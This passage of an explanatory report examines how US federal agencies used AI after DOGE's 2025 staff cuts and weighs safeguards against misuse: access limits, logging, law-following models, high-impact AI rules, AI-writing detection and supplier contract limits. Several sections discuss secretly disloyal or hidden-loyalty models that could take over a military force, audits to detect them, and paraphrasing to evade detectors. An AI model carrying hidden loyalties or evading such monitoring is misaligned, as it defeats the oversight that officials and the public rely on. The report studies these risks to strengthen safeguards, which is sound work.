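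In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 early-career technology workers for two-year jobs on federal computer systems and AI. Filling every place would replace less than half a percent of the year's net loss of federal workers. In November 2026 OPM's director and the transportation secretary were urging students in Texas to consider federal careers, according to Newhouse's *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (2026). The government would have less need to recruit if AI had replaced its staff.

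Cutting staff is therefore distinct from replacing them with AI, but the cuts can lead to replacement. Salvaggio expected officials to use AI as an excuse for removing people. An official at the Department of Agriculture has since given staff losses as a reason to rely on AI. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, a manager and security lead in the department's technology office, told a conference in October 2026 that having a person check each AI task was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. He was giving his own view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that people should stay involved.

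VA's disability claims are the best place to look for AI replacing federal workers. About 2,600 claims examiners have left since January 2025, and by August 2026 VA had hired 19. VA officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims, despite the earlier proposal to use it to speed up the work (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, said some employees had reported that the new technology was producing incorrect information. If VA keeps deciding as many claims with so many fewer examiners, either its tools are doing part of their work or the remaining examiners are spending less time on each file, and the staffing figures alone cannot show which.

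The government has all but stopped hiring food inspectors, even though much of their job is physical and a language model cannot fill the gap. So a hiring freeze is not evidence that anyone has a machine ready to do the work.

### What models can do now

AI has changed a great deal since DOGE used it. The tools at VA and NEH each answered a fixed question about a short piece of text. By late 2026 the leading models also worked as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps by themselves, including opening files, running programs and correcting their mistakes.

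METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure it calls the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025, when Lavingia wrote his script and Fox questioned ChatGPT, the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The contrast with VA's tool is even greater, because Lavingia was using a model that was already old.

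Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. The models did worse on tasks where quality is a matter of judgment. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a program can check an answer immediately.

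Researchers also argue about what the time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so progress through that range looks more impressive than it was. Outside that range, longer tasks were steadily harder. Progress since March 2025 has been above the 30-minute mark, so this flaw does not account for it, although Fithian's analysis came out before METR's November update.

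A more damaging criticism is that forecasts based on METR's measure overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At a required success rate of 80 percent, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models could handle in practice and 41 times what Google's could. Government work is not AI research, but both involve missing files, unclear instructions and having to ask colleagues for information.

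Reliability, rather than the length of the task, is now the main obstacle in casework. Many benefit claims and contract reviews take a trained person well under 27 hours, but a 50 percent success rate, though adequate for measuring progress, is far too low for deciding who gets a pension.

An agent of late 2026 could probably have avoided many of the VA tool's mistakes by reading each contract to the end and looking up its value in the public spending database. But it would still have needed someone to define what made a consultant necessary, or to find out whether a hospital had staff to spare for maintaining ceiling lifts. Fox's question about DEI would also still have been vague, even if the agent had answered it more fluently.

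### What agencies have put to use

Federal agencies have adopted AI widely, but much more cautiously than the best models would allow. Caputo notes that they reported 3,611 uses in the government's inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". The White House budget office uses that term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. About one use in eight is therefore close to the kind of decision that worries critics. The totals do not show how many of these are agents, or how often an official overrules them.

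The clearest example of an agent in casework is still a trial. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an IRS official said in November 2026 that the agency was piloting an agent to help employees with "rote" tasks after its systems had flagged a possible fraud. Helping an employee work on a case is very different from deciding whether a taxpayer has committed fraud, although much depends on how closely the employee checks the agent's work.

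Elsewhere, agencies use AI mainly to save time. Will reports that a State Department official estimated the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, which is 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if every remaining federal employee saved as much, the time saved would make up for less than half of the 11 percent of permanent staff the government lost in 2025. At one research center of the National Institutes of Health, staff have moved within a year from using AI for personal productivity to building applications for specific purposes.

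AI's role in writing regulations has also grown since DOGE's experiments at HUD. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports increasing concern that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

None of these accounts describes a federal agent that grants or denies a benefit, ends a contract or stops a payment on its own. Better models alone will not change that, since an agent can do only what its permissions allow. Even Rojas, who thought constant human checking was unaffordable, wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". An agent restricted this way could do little for a president trying to get around officials, however capable it was, while a much weaker model could do more with write access to a payment system and nobody checking what it did.

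## Safeguards, judged against what happened in 2025

The oldest safeguard is restricting what people and programs can do inside a computer system, and federal agencies already had rules for this when DOGE arrived. Most of the newer proposals come from Davidson and colleagues and from Forethought's later article on government use of AI. Both concern AI far more capable than the tools DOGE used, so the events of 2025 don't test how well their proposals would restrain it. The events do show which safeguards depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain.

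### Access limits and logs

Least privilege would have made the most difference at OPM, where Hogan himself wrote that the DOGE engineers had never needed the personnel files. It would have prevented much of the access that Judge Cote later found unlawful, but not the "Fork in the Road" email, because career staff extracted the addresses. At Treasury, a second person checking the request would probably have noticed that Elez's account had write access. Nobody used that access, so noticing it would not have changed the payments.

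Treasury's Secure Payment System already requires two people for each payment schedule. Davidson and colleagues want something similar for advanced AI. Separate teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several senior officials would have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. A court might also be able to veto those orders.

Requiring a second person's signature adds little unless that person can refuse without risking being fired by the first. At NEH, McDonald objected to many of the cancellations and then told Fox and Cavanaugh that it was their decision. At OPM, Ezell asked for urgent access for three more people, and his own agency granted it the next day.

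Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not delete at will. Software would flag suspicious entries to a congressional committee or a special court. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than human officials, because models write out their reasoning and other AI systems can read all of it.

Ordinary computer logs proved useful in 2025. GAO used them to correct the dates in Gioeli's sworn statement about Elez's write access, but Krause's over-the-shoulder viewing left no record under his name. Administrative access at OPM could also, depending on the system, include the power to erase logs, so someone outside the agency needs a copy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend tamper-proof logging, strict access controls and programs to catch disloyal insiders, all of which they consider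 seriously underdeveloped.

At NEH, a log would have affected the lawsuit more than the grant decisions. The grantees' lawyers could have asked for the ChatGPT records by name, instead of receiving 27 documents that never mentioned AI. The log would have needed to include the prompts, because Fox's one-line question showed how little consideration each grant had received.

### AI that follows the law and an agency's purpose

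Davidson and colleagues propose training government AI to obey the law and, if possible, to accept only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution using it. For example, an AI at a tax agency would help collect taxes but refuse to pick audit targets for the president's party. Forethought suggests, as a narrower minimum, that government AI should refuse to help undermine the constitutional order.

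ChatGPT would probably have answered Fox anyway. Asking whether a grant description relates to DEI is legal, and the question gave no indication that a "yes" could end the grant. Even a model told of the plan would have had to predict a constitutional ruling that came 13 months later. The purpose rule might have done more at VA. A model given the whole contract and the department's duty to care for patients could have objected to cancelling maintenance of the ceiling lifts.

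Someone also has to decide what the law means when it is unclear. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for an AI system to do this, and see a danger in each:

- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, which would give that person power that nobody else could see in the text.
- It could predict what a court or committee would decide, but then the committee could seize power by issuing outrageous rulings that the AI obeyed.
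- It could interpret the text itself, and might then act on a loophole that no sensible official would accept.

One proposed safeguard is to test models on a huge number of difficult cases before anyone relies on them. DOGE's access to records would have been such a case. Judge Cote found the access at OPM unlawful, but the Fourth Circuit had refused to block it, and the Supreme Court let similar work continue at SSA. A model trained to refuse clearly illegal orders would have had little reason to refuse to help with this access in early 2025.

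The company that trains a model can remove such limits, and the agency buying it can demand their removal. An official who meets a refusal can also try a different model. Banerjee and Aarne's audits for hidden loyalties are designed to detect secret or unauthorized tampering, so an AI system that a president had openly ordered to have singular loyalty would pass them.

### Rules for high-impact AI

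The main federal rules on AI are in M-25-21, a memo from the White House budget office. *Memo 25-21*, an entry in AGORA's AI policy database, dates it to 3 April 2025, the day after Fox sent most of the NEH termination notices. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, arrange an independent review and keep them under human oversight, according to OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

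An agency has to stop using a system that does not comply, unless its own chief AI officer waives the requirement. The agency must publish each waiver and report it to the budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The officers who can grant these waivers also have the job of promoting AI at their agencies. A White House fact sheet quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

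The memo replaced a Biden-era one that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, already required risk assessments and safeguards for high-impact systems. Rules of this kind were in place while Lavingia and Fox were working, and they did not prevent either project. The definition also lets agencies argue that the rules don't cover a system. VA could say that its staff reviewed every contract, so the model's output was not a principal basis for any cancellation. NEH would have found that harder to argue for the grants where Fox adopted ChatGPT's answer.

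Independent testing would have improved VA's list. The tool gave about 1,100 contracts the same false value of $34 million. If it processed all 76,000 contracts, a random sample of 300 would have included about four with that value (300 × 1,100 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 4.3), and a tester could have found the error by checking those contracts in the public spending database. Testing would have helped less at NEH, where Fox and Cavanaugh also targeted hundreds of grants that ChatGPT had not connected to DEI.

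Caputo proposes that courts enforce this kind of care. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system that contributed to a decision, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The agency would have to go through a formal process before making any update that amounted to rewriting the rule the system applied. Judges would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

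At VA, such a dossier would have recorded the changes Lavingia made after a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. A president could not repeal a standard that judges apply, but judges would see the dossier only if someone sued. VA employees who doubted a cancellation might never have sued.

### What outsiders can see

Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition, last updated on 13 April 2026, lists the 3,611 uses mentioned earlier, 445 of them high-impact. Agencies write their own entries, and the inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses elsewhere. Government auditors have found earlier inventories incomplete or inaccurate. A yearly list would also have been too slow in 2025, when Lavingia built his tool in two days and VA had its results within weeks.

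Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried a method that does not rely on agencies' reports. Their pilot study, presented at a workshop in July 2026, looked for signs of AI writing in 3,068 public documents from four US and six Chinese sources. They took up to 100 documents per source for each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, stopping on 25 April 2026. The 2021 documents served as a baseline because they predate the wide use of language models. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections, estimated whether AI had written each one, and scored the document from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text).

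| Source | Average score in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All US sources | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| All Chinese sources | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| China's internet regulator | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| China's science ministry | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

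In 2021 every source scored close to zero. By 2026 four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. A score of 0.05 could mean that AI wrote all of one document in twenty, or a twentieth of every document. The two US sources closest to AI policymaking, the White House science office and the Federal Register, showed no sign of it, but the science office's 2026 result is based on only five documents.

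Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that writers can evade detectors by paraphrasing, and that differences in language and type of document make the two countries hard to compare. Independent evidence of how well Pangram works on Chinese text is limited, and Pangram partly funded the study. Even a perfect detector would show only who uses AI to write, so it could not identify who uses AI to make decisions.

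The method would have missed what DOGE did. VA's list and NEH's spreadsheet were internal documents. DOGE's plans to have AI write repeals of regulations might have left traces in the Federal Register, but the study sampled only entries containing AI keywords, so it would have missed most housing or consumer rules. Someone monitoring deregulation could run the same test on published repeals.

### Several suppliers, and limits in their contracts

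Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single company could use secretly disloyal models to take over the whole force. Different companies' systems could also monitor each other. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the budget office's rules on buying AI also encourage competition, and they require contracts that let agencies keep checking a system's performance.

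DOGE's tools already came from several companies, including OpenAI and Google. Having several suppliers did not restrain DOGE, because the trouble at VA and NEH came from the instructions and the people who gave them. A supplier could in theory have refused such uses, but Forethought points out that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep data on how the customer uses a model.

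A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested how far a supplier's terms can limit the government's use of AI. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were "purely contractual", since the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used its models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September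 a Washington appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law, accepting Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models could shut down during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

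Davidson and colleagues counted contract terms among the stronger safeguards because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms alone, but it could go elsewhere and make refusal very expensive for the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Having several suppliers protects against a disloyal one but also makes a principled one easier to replace. Suppliers' limits would be stronger if every company had to include them, which would take a law. Forethought also suggests that AI researchers could each pledge not to work on certain uses, since they would be hard to replace.

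### Equal AI for Congress, courts and inspectors general

If a president's staff can use AI to search millions of records, the people who check on them may need it too. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving trusted outsiders, including lawmakers from several parties and independent auditors, AI as capable as the head of state's. Where that is too dangerous, they recommend at least letting these outsiders monitor its use. Forethought also recommends training and custom tools for lawmakers and judges, more capacity for GAO to audit national security uses of AI, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technology.

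In 2025 the overseers mostly lacked information, as the unanswered requests from GAO and lawmakers show. Even a better model cannot analyze documents that an agency withholds, but AI would have helped more with records that were already public. GAO's audit of DOGE's claimed savings came out in August 2026, but a congressional office with a good model could have compared many of the contract claims with public spending data within days of DOGE publishing them.

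Congress and the courts also need their own AI contracts. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. GSA is part of the executive branch. Six months later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The August 2026 ruling blocked that order, but a legislature that buys its AI through the executive branch could still lose it when the two branches are in conflict.

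### The case for disclosed, rule-bound AI

In a September 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders warned against concluding from DOGE that government should avoid AI. They thought AI could do preliminary document reviews in Social Security disability cases, where about 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision. It could also translate public services into more languages and help immigration judges with the routine part of a backlog of millions of cases. People in Ireland had removed outdated laws without a partisan aim, and AI could speed up such work. The DOGE deregulation tool used similar methods, but its sponsors had already decided that about half the rules should go.

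They wanted public disclosure of each use, along with ethical rules that independent inspectors would enforce and the law would back. VA came close to disclosure by accident when Lavingia put a version of his code online. That helped outsiders find its faults, but nothing required VA to wait for their comments before it acted on the list. Disclosure would have protected patients better with such a wait.

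Schneier and Sanders also wrote that DOGE and the administration had ignored transparency and privacy requirements and fired inspectors general. They recommended, in part, electing leaders who act in the public interest. That is sensible advice to voters, but safeguards matter most when a leader does not want them.

### When the executive controls the safeguards

Most of these safeguards would belong to the branch of government they are meant to restrain.

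| Safeguard | Who could remove or weaken it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits, second approvals and logs | Agency heads and their technology chiefs | Copies of the logs outside the agency |
| AI that follows the law | The company that trains it, or an agency that demands a different version | A law on what agencies may buy, with independent tests |
| Rules for high-impact AI | An agency's chief AI officer, by waiver, or the budget office, by a new memo | Putting the rules into a statute |
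| Several suppliers with limits on use | Officials who choose the contractors | A law requiring the same limits from every supplier |
| Equal AI for overseers | GSA, if it buys the AI, or Congress, by cutting the money | Separate budgets and contracts for Congress and the courts |

Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but they argue for building them anyway. Other powerful people may defend a rule that protects them too, and a safeguard that costs little is hard to attack as wasteful. Even a powerful leader has an interest in limits that also bind a rival. Davidson and colleagues also expect many abuses to be opportunistic, committed by people who would never have sought the power but find they already have it.

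The voter-roll episode at SSA supports this last point, because the political group approached DOGE members who already had access for another purpose. Tighter limits would have left those members with less to offer. The argument is weaker for the access itself, which Trump required in DOGE's founding order on his first day in office.

Forethought sees an opportunity for lawmakers to attach rules on AI to the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. But the Privacy Act had been law for half a century when OPM broke it, and Cote's ruling came 21 months later. Statutes are hard for a president to repeal but slow to enforce. A technical limit works immediately, since an engineer without an account cannot read a file, but an agency head can remove the limit by having an account created.

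Congress could combine the two through a technical limit that an agency head could not lift alone, such as requiring GAO's approval before anyone received administrative access to a system as sensitive as OPM's. The Justice Department would probably object that an arm of Congress may not control executive decisions, as it did in 1991 over GAO's power over certifying officers, and the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter lends support to that objection. Requiring agencies to send GAO each system's access log automatically would be easier to defend, because it would give GAO no power to block anything. With those logs, GAO could have known about the new accounts at OPM in January 2025 without waiting for an agency to answer its questions.
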